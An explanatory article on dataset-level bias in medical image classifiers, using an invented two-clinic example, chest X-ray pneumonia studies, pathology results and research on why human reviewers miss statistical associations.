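# Dataset-level bias: patterns that no single example shows, and why neural networks learn them

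## What it means for a bias to sit in a dataset and not in an image

Dataset-level bias is a misleading association that holds across a collection of training examples but cannot be seen in any single one. In a typical case, one clinic's camera leaves a slight colour tint on its photographs, and the same clinic happens to supply most of the cancers in the collection. Even if every photograph is normal and every diagnosis is correct, the tint and cancer appear together far more often than they would by chance. A computer program trained on the collection can learn to treat the tint as a sign of cancer.

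Large medical datasets are especially prone to this kind of bias because researchers often build them by merging images from hospitals with different machines and different patients. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts a well-known example in which a pneumonia detector learned to recognise hospitals and relied on how common pneumonia was in each. Such a detector does well on ordinary tests but worse at a hospital that contributed no images to the dataset.

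### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each possible answer or, in the simplest medical case, one score for "disease". Today it is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that starts from the pixel values and contains many adjustable numbers. Its developers gather example images, each with a label, the answer attached to it ("melanoma" or "no melanoma"), rather than writing rules such as "ragged borders are suspicious". In training, the network computes a score for an example, a formula measures how far that score is from the label, and every adjustable number changes slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats through the whole collection, usually many times.

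The procedure does not separate medical evidence from everything else in the picture. Anything in an image that helps predict the label is a cue, such as the outline of a mole, or the colour of the lamp if it correlates with the diagnosis.

Developers test a trained network on a random subset of the images that they held back from training. In this internal test, the images are new to the network but come from the same sources (hospitals, departments, scanners or public datasets) as the training images. An external test uses images from other sources.

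Researchers usually report a disease detector's performance as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

### Two clinics and a warm tint

Suppose two skin clinics each give 500 photographs to a shared collection. Clinic A takes referrals from other doctors, so it sees a lot of cancer. Clinic B screens the general public. Clinic A's camera gives its photographs a slightly warmer tint.

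| | Cancers | Other lesions | Share with cancer | Tint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 200 | 300 | 40% | warm |
| Clinic B | 20 | 480 | 4% | neutral |

A classifier could ignore the lesion and label every photograph with a warm tint as cancer. It would find 200 of the 220 cancers (91%) and correctly clear 480 of the 780 other lesions (62%). Its AUC would be about 0.76, which is modest but well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An internal test would give roughly the same figures, because the held-back photographs have the same two tints and the same mixture of patients.

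At a third clinic with one camera, every photograph has the same tint, so the rule gives every patient the same answer and its AUC drops to 0.5. The problem is also visible without the third clinic, because the rule's AUC is 0.5 within clinic A and within clinic B. Its higher AUC on the two clinics combined comes entirely from comparing cancers at one clinic with harmless lesions at the other.

The prevalence of the disease in a group is the share of the group's images that show it, here 40% and 4%. The clinic is a confounder, a variable linked to both the image (through the camera) and the label (through the kind of patient who comes in), which creates a misleading association between them. "Warm tint means cancer" is a shortcut, a prediction rule that works on the data at hand because of a confounder and fails where the association does not hold.

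A real network would combine the tint with the lesion's appearance, which makes the bias harder to notice. For example, a lesion may have an appearance that is three times as common among cancers as among harmless lesions. At clinic A, the odds of cancer before anyone looks at the lesion are 200 to 300, and the appearance triples them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. At clinic B, the starting odds are 20 to 480, and tripling them gives 1 to 8, or 11%. The network would therefore give the same lesion a 67% probability of cancer with a warm tint and 11% without one.

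Both numbers are correct for the pooled data, so it makes sense to attribute the bias to the dataset before blaming the network. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) defines dataset bias as bias that would show up even in a "perfect" model, one with no error on its training data or on new data of the same kind. Using a better network or training for longer will therefore not remove it.

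### A trace in the image, an association in the set

The shortcut in the example required both that each photograph from clinic A carry a trace of where it came from and that the clinics contribute different numbers of cancers. If both clinics had used the same camera, the tint would not have predicted cancer, even with different cancer rates. If each clinic had sent 110 cancers and 390 other lesions, the collection would still have held 220 cancers and 500 warm photographs, but the rule would have found half of the cancers and cleared half of the other lesions, no better than a coin flip.

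An identity that Jones and Glocker use shows how the two fit together. They wrote it for groups of patients, such as men and women, but the algebra is the same for clinics. Let x be the image, y the diagnosis and a the clinic:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

The network learns to estimate the left side, the probability of the diagnosis given the image. On the right, p(a | x) is the probability of the clinic given the image, and p(y | x, a) is the probability of the diagnosis given both the image and the clinic. If the image identifies the clinic with certainty, the sum reduces to a single term and the network can apply a separate rule to each clinic. If the image contains no trace of the clinic, p(a | x) is the clinic's share of the collection, and the two rules are mixed in the same proportions for every image. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) audited a public skin-image collection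 in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* and called the two ingredients detectability and utility. Detectability is how well an attribute can be inferred from the image, and utility is how much information the attribute provides about the label.

A trained network handles one image at a time, so it can exploit a dataset-level bias only if the image itself contains a trace of it, such as a warm tint. The association between the tint and cancer is visible only across the collection, where warm photographs show cancer ten times as often as neutral ones. The network learns this association during training, when it processes the whole collection, and stores it in its adjustable numbers. A dermatologist looking at one photograph might notice the tint but could not tell from that photograph what the tint is associated with.

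In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three large collections of ordinary web photographs a picture came from. They tested it on new pictures one at a time, so it could not use the statistics of a batch. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

None of this proves that a particular network uses a particular trace. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that scanner or hospital information may be recoverable from a model's internal numbers even if it plays no part in the model's diagnoses. To show that it does, researchers have to change the cue, or break its link with the label, and check whether the predictions change.

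### Faint traces, plain objects and the make-up of the collection

The tint in the example is faint, and many real traces may be even fainter. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes visible things in the frame, such as chest drains, pen marks and text, from traces of the imaging process. Noise, exposure settings and the characteristics of a particular device affect the whole image and may be invisible to the human eye.

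Some indirect evidence suggests that such traces matter in skin images. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) describes networks trained on photographs with a black box over the lesion, hiding at least 70% of the picture. These networks still reached an AUC of 0.71. The AUC fell to 0.60 when the team also replaced the background with an average one, so a good part of the signal came from outside the lesion. The team then labeled 3,466 images by hand for seven visible artifacts, including rulers, hair, ink and gel bubbles, and found only modest correlations with malignancy. Many weak cues may add up, but Bissoto and colleagues thought it more probable that the networks relied on subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot detect. This conjecture fits the results, though they concede that the skin around a lesion may hold legitimate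 information.

Anyone can see a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion, and in any one photograph it just shows how big the lesion is. But clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, as Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO*, so rulers can become associated with cancer for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. Dark corners, which come from the round lens of the skin microscope, are just as ordinary, and neither feature would make a single image look suspect. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found dark corners in 9,187 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a widely used public collection, and ruler marks in 3,445.

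Counting reveals the pattern. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) tabulated hand annotations for 2,000 malignant and 2,001 benign skin images. Dark frames appeared in 26% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, and rulers in 29% and 21%. On those images, the rule "frame means cancer" would have an AUC of about 0.60 and "ruler means cancer" about 0.54, so both are weaker predictors than the invented tint. Even so, when the team pasted dark frames onto test images, one of their three networks changed its answer on 67% of them, every time from benign to malignant. Another changed its answer on only 7%.

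The evidence on rulers is less clear. According to the text of the same paper, they appear more often with benign lesions, but its table shows the opposite. Pasting rulers into images mostly pushed the networks' predictions towards benign, and *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) reports a shift in the same direction. The test is imperfect, because the hand-counted sample may differ from the training data and a pasted ruler also covers some skin. But there is no reason to expect rulers to go with the same diagnosis in every dataset. They go with cancer in one collection and could go with harmless moles in another, depending on who measured which lesions.

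That leaves the make-up of the collection, meaning how many images each source contributed and how many of them show disease. No single image contains this information, so enlarging clinic A's photographs would not reveal the 40% figure. The make-up can also change while the images stay the same. Removing some of clinic A's cancers, or adding healthy patients from another source, changes how well the tint predicts disease. Rulers and dark corners can also become associated with disease, for example if one clinic uses rulers routinely and also treats sicker patients. Attia and Mukherjee note that the shape of the dark ring differs between devices and therefore between clinics, so that this visible feature also indicates where an image was taken.

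### Wrong labels, overfitting and social bias

Dataset-level bias is easy to confuse with other faults in data, such as wrong labels. A second reader who checked all 1,000 diagnoses in the two-clinic collection would find none to correct. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) also explicitly excludes mislabelled examples from its definition of the problem. It uses the example of a set of handwritten digits in which each digit mostly appears in one colour. A network trained on this set may misclassify an orange 0 as a 4, because colour is easier to learn than shape.

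Label errors become a dataset-level problem when they are more common in data from some sources than from others. Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less reliably in some languages than in others. They also ran an experiment on eleven combinations of a medical dataset and a patient attribute. In each, they relabelled a random quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained disease detectors on the result and tested them on clean data. The detectors showed no statistically significant loss in accuracy where a classifier could identify the patient's group from the images only with an AUC below 0.9. Where the group was easier to identify, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group.

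A network overfits when it memorises its training examples and learns little that carries over to new ones. An internal test exposes overfitting but not a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues use this difference to distinguish the two. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons, but the training pictures always have stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network learns to classify the shapes by their position, so it does very well on new pictures with the same layout but can only guess once the shapes can appear anywhere.

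Liu and He ran a control to check for memorising. They drew three fake datasets at random from a single photo collection, so there was no real difference to find, and trained a network to tell them apart. With few enough pictures, the network scored 100% on the training images by memorising them, but only about 33% on new ones. The 84.7% on real collections was measured on new pictures, so memorising cannot explain it.

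Social bias, the unfair treatment of groups of people, overlaps considerably with dataset bias. Liu and He distinguish the two with the example of a collection of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but very unrepresentative of the world. But sex, race and skin colour can play the same role as the camera in the example of the two clinics. Attia and Mukherjee observe that if photographs of one diagnosis come more often from people with lighter skin, a model can take the healthy skin around the lesion as evidence for that diagnosis. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) reports that both sex and race can act as shortcuts in detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, through features that people do not see. In such cases, the patients who get wrong answers come disproportionately from one group.

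## What pooling hospitals does: the pneumonia experiments

The two skin clinics in the previous section are imaginary, but real hospital data can have the same structure. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from this study. Of the study's 158,323 X-rays, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), a research hospital in Maryland; 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York; and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The prevalence of pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

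The team tested whether an X-ray network trained at one hospital would work at another, which to their knowledge nobody had checked. They started with a standard network already trained to classify ordinary photographs and trained three versions, one on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and the test images, so a network could not score well by recognising patients. They used the Indiana X-rays only as an external test of these detectors.

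| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did significantly worse at the other training hospital than at its own. Neither network's AUC in Indiana differed significantly from its AUC at its own hospital. The pooled network had the highest internal AUC, 0.931, but its AUC in Indiana was significantly lower.

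The bottom row is surprising because the pooled network's score on the combined patients does not fall between its scores on NIH patients (0.733) and Mount Sinai patients (0.805).

### Why the joint score exceeds both hospitals' scores

AUC is based on comparing pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. When the test set includes two hospitals, the patients in a pair can come from different hospitals.

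The published accuracy figures imply about 3,000 pneumonia cases among the 8,388 Mount Sinai test X-rays and about 260 among the 22,062 from NIH. With those counts, a rule that labels every Mount Sinai X-ray "pneumonia" and every NIH X-ray "no pneumonia", without using the image, would flag 3,000 of the 3,260 X-rays with pneumonia (a sensitivity of 92.0%) and clear 21,802 of the 27,190 without it (a specificity of 80.2%).

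For a yes/no rule like this, the AUC follows directly from those two numbers. The rule ranks a pair correctly when it flags the pneumonia case and clears the other patient, which happens with probability Se × Sp. When it gives both patients the same answer, the pair is a tie and counts as half:

AUC = Se·Sp + ½[Se(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)Sp] = (Se + Sp)/2 = (0.920 + 0.802)/2 = 0.861

Zech and colleagues report the same figure, 0.861, for a rule that ranks patients only by the average prevalence at their hospital, without using their X-rays. They added this comparison after outside reviewers had seen the analysis. The network trained on Mount Sinai's X-rays did almost no better than this rule on the joint test set, scoring 0.862.

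The same counts show where the pooled network's 0.931 came from. The joint AUC is a weighted average over four kinds of pair. The study gives the network's AUC for the two kinds that stay within one hospital, which leaves little room for the rest:

| Pneumonia case from | Other patient from | Share of pairs | Pooled network's AUC on these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 74% | about 0.98 or more (calculated) |
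| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 6% | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | not reported |

Nearly three quarters of the comparisons set a Mount Sinai pneumonia case against an NIH patient without pneumonia, and the network got almost all of them right. Pooling raised the joint AUC to 0.931, from 0.862 with training at Mount Sinai alone. Within Mount Sinai, the AUC rose only from 0.802 to 0.805, and within NIH, the pooled network scored slightly lower than the one trained at NIH alone. The gain came from comparisons between hospitals, which don't help a Mount Sinai doctor, who already knows which hospital the patient is in.

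The team set the cutoff on each test set so that the pooled network caught 95% of the pneumonia cases. The network then raised a false alarm for 29% of patients without pneumonia in the joint test set, 55% at Mount Sinai alone, and 77% at NIH alone.

The pooled network's AUC in Indiana was no lower than at either of the hospitals whose data trained it. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is therefore easy to misread as an example of what the review *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns about, inflated internal results that "collapse under external validation". The 0.931 did not describe the network's performance at any hospital, and scoring NIH and Mount Sinai separately would have shown this without outside data.

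### Reading the hospital from the X-ray

To check whether the X-rays contained information about the hospital, the team trained another network to identify where each image came from. It was right for 22,050 of the 22,062 NIH test X-rays (99.95%), 8,386 of the 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of the 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

Some of the traces were ordinary objects. Before taking an X-ray, technicians place a small metal token on or beside the patient to mark the left or right side. These tokens often looked different across hospitals, and they strongly influenced the network's answer.

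The network could also identify the hospital from parts of the image other than the tokens. Its final layers divide an image into a 7 by 7 grid of regions, and the team calculated what the network would predict from each region alone. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital as NIH with at least 95% certainty. The count ranged from 21 to all 49. Zech and colleagues suggest that the network could be using slight differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images.

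The map probably makes the traces look more widespread than they are. Each square's value also depends on parts of the image outside it, as Zech notes in a blog post about the work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*. A token in the corner could affect several squares. Still, the result gives little reason to think that cropping out the tokens would hide which hospital an image came from.

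### Two scanners in one hospital

Using data from only one hospital does not necessarily solve the problem. Many of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too ill to go to the X-ray department. The team trained a network to tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

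The team later found that the wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and with distinctive text on them. These differences were obvious, but the researchers noticed them only after looking through the images by hand.

The department was easy to detect but not very useful for predicting pneumonia. The wards supplied 93% of the portable X-rays with a known department, and pneumonia prevalence was fairly close in the two departments. By the formula above, a rule that flagged every ward patient would have an AUC of only about 0.51. The study did not test whether the pneumonia detectors used the department. The danger would be greater if one scanner served intensive care and another served outpatients.

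The blog post gives more direct, though anecdotal, evidence of shortcuts within one hospital. Zech made heatmaps showing which parts of an X-ray raised or lowered the score of a network trained on NIH images. One patient had visible signs of pneumonia in the lower right lung. The network gave this X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, higher than for about 97% of the dataset, but the largest positive contributions came from the bottom edge of the image. Two of the most suspicious parts of the lung lowered the score. In other X-rays, the printed word "PORTABLE" raised the score.

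Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for very sick patients, so this cue could keep working at a new hospital, and an external test might not expose it. The NIH data do not record which X-rays were portable, so Zech could not measure how strong the association was.

### Moving the pneumonia and nothing else

The team still had to check whether the pneumonia detectors used which hospital a patient came from. NIH and Mount Sinai differed in many ways besides prevalence. For example, the average patient was 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH. To isolate the effect of prevalence, the team built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, and kept the rate equal for men and women.

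They then trained a network on each dataset. Each internal test set had the same division of cases as its training data, and the external test again used all the Indiana X-rays. The AUCs below come from the study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), except those in the column for a hospital-only rule, which come from applying the formula above to the intended prevalences.

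| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital-only rule | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal prevalence, the internal and external scores were practically the same. As the difference in prevalence between the hospitals grew, the internal score rose, while the score in Indiana was always lower than in the balanced case. The differences in age, scanners and labelling were present in all five datasets, including the balanced one, so they cannot explain the rise on their own.

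In the bottom two rows, the internal AUC rose whether most of the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai or at NIH, as one would expect if the networks learned whichever hospital went with the disease. Mount Sinai's patients were older and sicker, so its X-rays might simply look more like pneumonia, but that alone should have lowered the AUC when most of the pneumonia was at NIH. The rise was somewhat smaller in that case, so sicker-looking patients may have contributed a little.

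Mount Sinai said in a press release that the networks "cheated at their predictive task". That description is a bit unfair, since using the hospital as a predictor reduced their error on the pooled data.

### Thirty-nine cases and three ways of labelling

The evidence that unequal datasets inflate internal scores is much stronger than the evidence that they lower scores at a new hospital. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUCs measured there are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, runs from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the network trained with the most pneumonia at Mount Sinai. The networks trained on the four unequal datasets all scored lower in Indiana than the balanced network, by 0.03 to 0.09, but each of their intervals overlaps the balanced network's. Zech and colleagues report significance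 tests for this experiment, but the tests compare each network's internal score with its own score in Indiana, not the networks' Indiana scores with each other.

The three sources also defined pneumonia differently. In Indiana, people read the radiologists' reports and assigned the labels by hand. NIH used a program with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the team trained a program on hand-labelled reports, and it counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. When the team tested this program on 122 reports, it found 34 of the 41 positive for pneumonia and correctly labelled 74 of the other 81 as negative.

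Part of Mount Sinai's 34.2% therefore reflects loose labelling, although its patients really were sicker. Most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The explanation of the joint score still holds, because a network can exploit a difference in prevalence whether it comes from the patients or the labels. But the loose labelling complicates the Indiana results. When nearly all the pneumonia in a training set comes from Mount Sinai, the network learns Mount Sinai's broad definition of the disease, which could lower its score in Indiana even without a shortcut. Networks trained on the two datasets with most of their pneumonia from Mount Sinai did score lowest in Indiana.

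### Pooling can also help

In the natural data, the pooled network had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than either single-hospital network (0.725 and 0.756), but the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. A real improvement would not be surprising, because the pooled network trained on more X-rays, from more varied patients and equipment. A network can learn a misleading association with the hospital and still get better at recognising the disease. The association arises because prevalence differs between the hospitals, so pooling hospitals with equal prevalence would not create it.

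Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the disease. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test on four public chest X-ray collections, each from a different hospital or hospital system, with nine labels. For each label and ordered pair of hospitals, they trained one network on the first hospital's images and another on images from both. They then measured each network's accuracy separately for diseased and non-diseased patients at each hospital and kept the lowest of the four numbers. Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (about 43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When they held the total number of training images constant, it fell in 51%.

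To test whether shortcuts were responsible, Compton and colleagues divided the test patients by whether a guess based only on their hospital would be right. If disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, such a guess is right for A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, and wrong for everyone else. In 37 of the 47 comparisons with a loss, accuracy rose for the patients this guess gets right and fell for the others. Better recognition of the disease would not be expected to lower accuracy for either group. Adding a hospital with little disease could also make a network less likely to predict disease in general, but that would affect diseased patients in both groups.

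Adding training data from another hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart. For pneumonia it rarely helped and often lowered that accuracy considerably, even though the prevalence of both conditions varied a lot between hospitals. Compton and colleagues think this is because an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network has less need to use the hospital as a cue. Zech's heatmaps support this explanation, since the network relied more on areas outside the relevant organ for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart. The explanation is plausible, but two conditions are not enough to establish it.

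Pooling without disease labels avoids the problem at that stage, because there is no label for the hospital to be associated with. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained a network to match altered copies of the same image, using unlabelled X-rays from NIH and Stanford. They then added a simple pneumonia classifier trained on labelled NIH images. On a third public dataset, the AUC was 0.780, compared with 0.674 for a network that had learned only from ordinary photographs. The improvement occurred even though a simple classifier could still tell NIH from Stanford with 98.9% accuracy from the network's internal numbers. The study had no comparison network trained on unlabelled X-rays from one hospital, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from pooling and how much from training on X-rays at all.

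### The same effect in tissue slides

Recent work has found similar problems in pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories cut, stain and scan their slides differently. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 large, general-purpose networks trained on tissue images, using data from 34 medical centres, and found that all 20 were sensitive to these differences, though some much more than others. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, describes a case in which a model classified clearly malignant tissue as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

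Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran an experiment much like the one with the five pneumonia datasets. They used six pathology networks and four tasks, such as telling two types of lung cancer apart, with slides from two centres for each task. They kept the number of training slides fixed and raised the association between centre and diagnosis in five steps. They measured this association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when centre and diagnosis are unrelated and 1 when each diagnosis comes from only one centre. Some early COVID-19 collections came close to 1. For pneumonia, V would be about 0.49 in the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays combined.

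Their test slides came from the same two centres but had no association between centre and diagnosis. This avoids the main weakness of the Indiana test, where a fall in accuracy could be due to the new hospital having different patients or another definition of the disease. Across the networks and tasks, accuracy fell as the association in the training data grew, in most cases substantially. The datasets were small, with only 39 slides of the rarer cancer in one breast-cancer task. On that task, CONCH and KEEP, two networks trained on text as well as images, lost little accuracy even when the association was strong.

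## Why people who review images miss the pattern

Reviewers usually check an image collection one image at a time, confirming that each is sharp, complete and correctly labelled. Every photograph in the two-clinic collection would pass this check. Reviewers could also watch for associations between images, but this is much harder than it sounds, even when the cue is as obvious as a ruler.

### How many images it takes

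Suppose a ruler appears in 10% of a collection's diseased images and 5% of its healthy ones. A reviewer who looks at 20 of each will see, on average, two rulers among the diseased images and one among the healthy ones. Chance easily hides such a small difference. The diseased group has more rulers in about 61% of such samples, the groups tie in 21%, and the healthy group has more in 17%.

A standard formula gives the number of images needed per group, n, when the cue appears in a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other:

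n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For the ruler, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 images per group. The reviewer would have to check about 860 images without a counting error and would still miss the difference one time in five. With 100 images per group, the chance of detecting it is about 27%.

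The number depends heavily on how strong the association is. The table shows the formula's results for this ruler, the two features that Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues counted in skin images, and the invented tint.

| Cue | Share of diseased images | Share of other images | Images needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler in the example above | 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| Rulers in skin images | 29% | 21% | about 460 |
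| Dark frames in skin images | 26% | 5% | about 43 |
| Warm tint at the two clinics | 91% | 38% | about 10 |

The task is harder in practice when diseased images are rare. Only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays showed pneumonia, so a reviewer going through them in random order would have to open about 36,000 to see 430 cases. The reviewer also doesn't know in advance which cue to count. With twenty candidate cues and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, one harmless cue will look suspicious on average. Using a stricter threshold to allow for this raises the number of images needed to detect the ruler pattern from 430 to about 820 per group.

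Ten cancers and ten other lesions should be enough to reveal the tint if the reviewer counts the tinted images in each group, so sample size doesn't explain why anyone would miss it.

### Judging an association by eye

Reviewers rarely count how often two features appear together. They form an impression instead, and psychologists have tested how accurate such impressions are. Correlation is the usual measure of an association's true strength. It is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly. The correlation between the warm tint and cancer is about 0.43.

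In *Informal covariation assessment* (1982), Jennings, Amabile and Ross tested how well ordinary people detect such relationships. *Prediction and judgment as indicators of sensitivity to covariation of continuous variables* (Well, Boyce and colleagues, 1988) describes one condition, in which people briefly studied ten pairs of numbers, decided whether the relationship was positive or negative, and marked its strength on a 100-point scale from "no relationship" to "perfect relationship". The answers varied a great deal. On average, people gave a correlation of 0.4 only 10 to 15 points, and their ratings reached the middle of the scale only when the true correlation was about 0.85, so they would barely have noticed a cue as strong as the tint.

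The low ratings are not necessarily mistakes. Well and colleagues point out that the correlation itself need not be the standard for judging them. Its square is an equally valid measure, and the square of 0.4 is 0.16, close to what people answered.

Their own experiment partly avoids this problem by comparing ratings with predictions. Forty students saw three sets of 60 number pairs, which supposedly showed the commuting distance and work efficiency of employees at three companies. The correlations were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Students who only looked at the pairs gave these sets average ratings of 30, 33 and 57, so they hardly distinguished a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.6. Fifteen of the 40 students put at least two of the sets in the wrong order or rated them the same, which is an error on any scale.

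Half of the students also predicted the second number from the first, and did so surprisingly well. For each extra unit of distance, their predictions changed by 0.07, 0.65 and 0.81 units in the three sets, where the best possible predictions would have changed by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. People can apparently absorb an association without being able to say how strong it is. But these students knew which two quantities to compare, whereas someone reviewing skin photographs first has to notice the tint among everything else in the picture.

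Reviewers miss the pattern partly because an association depends on four numbers: how many images have both the cue and the disease, only the cue, only the disease, and neither. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2021) write in *Illusory Correlation* that people rely mostly on the first number, because cases in which both things occur are more memorable than non-events. A reviewer might remember 100 cancers photographed with a ruler, but that number means little without the share of harmless lesions that also have one. Working out that share requires counting the photographs without rulers, which reviewers are unlikely to remember.

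Using all four numbers does not guarantee a correct answer either. In the experiments in *A Rule Analysis of Judgments of Covariation Between Events*, the most common strategy among school and college students was to compare the number of cases that fit a relationship with the number that contradict it. This can give the wrong answer when the disease is uncommon. Suppose a scanner trace appears in 90 of 100 diseased images (90%) and 540 of 900 healthy ones (60%). The trace is associated with disease, but only 450 images fit that pattern (90 diseased with the trace and 360 healthy without it) and 550 contradict it, so someone using this strategy would conclude that the trace is associated with health.

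### Seeing the links one expects

People also see associations that do not exist. Watts and colleagues describe a study by Chapman and Chapman (1967) of a personality test in which patients draw people. When clinical psychologists listed the features of a drawing that they took as signs of particular traits, 91% said that unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head indicates intelligence. Earlier research had contradicted such links.

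The Chapmans then showed students drawings along with statements about the people who had supposedly made them, for example that the man was suspicious of others. They assigned the statements at random, so no feature of the drawings was associated with any trait. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians. In 1969 the Chapmans got a similar result with inkblot tests.

Training may not stop people from seeing links that don't exist. In a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham, which Watts and colleagues also describe, students read behavioural statements paired with the scales of a common personality questionnaire. Undergraduates reported non-existent links for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported them for nine.

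These experiments used drawings and questionnaires rather than medical images, and they tested for false associations rather than missed ones. Still, they suggest that a reviewer's impressions are likely to favor patterns the reviewer expects. A reviewer will easily find examples of ragged borders, which make sense as a sign of cancer, but has no reason to think of a warm tint, which has no medical meaning.

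### Looking for disease and not at the camera

People can also overlook very obvious things while they look for something else. In the best-known medical demonstration (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists searched five sets of chest CT scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this study and later work.

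In a later study, 699 anaesthetists and trainees worked through five simulated surgical cases online. The chest X-ray in the last case had a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart. Only 34 people (4.9%) reported it, an even lower rate than in the earlier study. The researchers asked only for comments on the case, so some participants may have seen the gorilla and not mentioned it.

Radiologists also miss findings that matter to patients. In another experiment, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 missed the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues caution that many studies of this kind cannot separate true inattention from other reasons for missing something. For instance, radiologists know that scans can contain incidental findings, so they may have been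 paying some attention to such findings.

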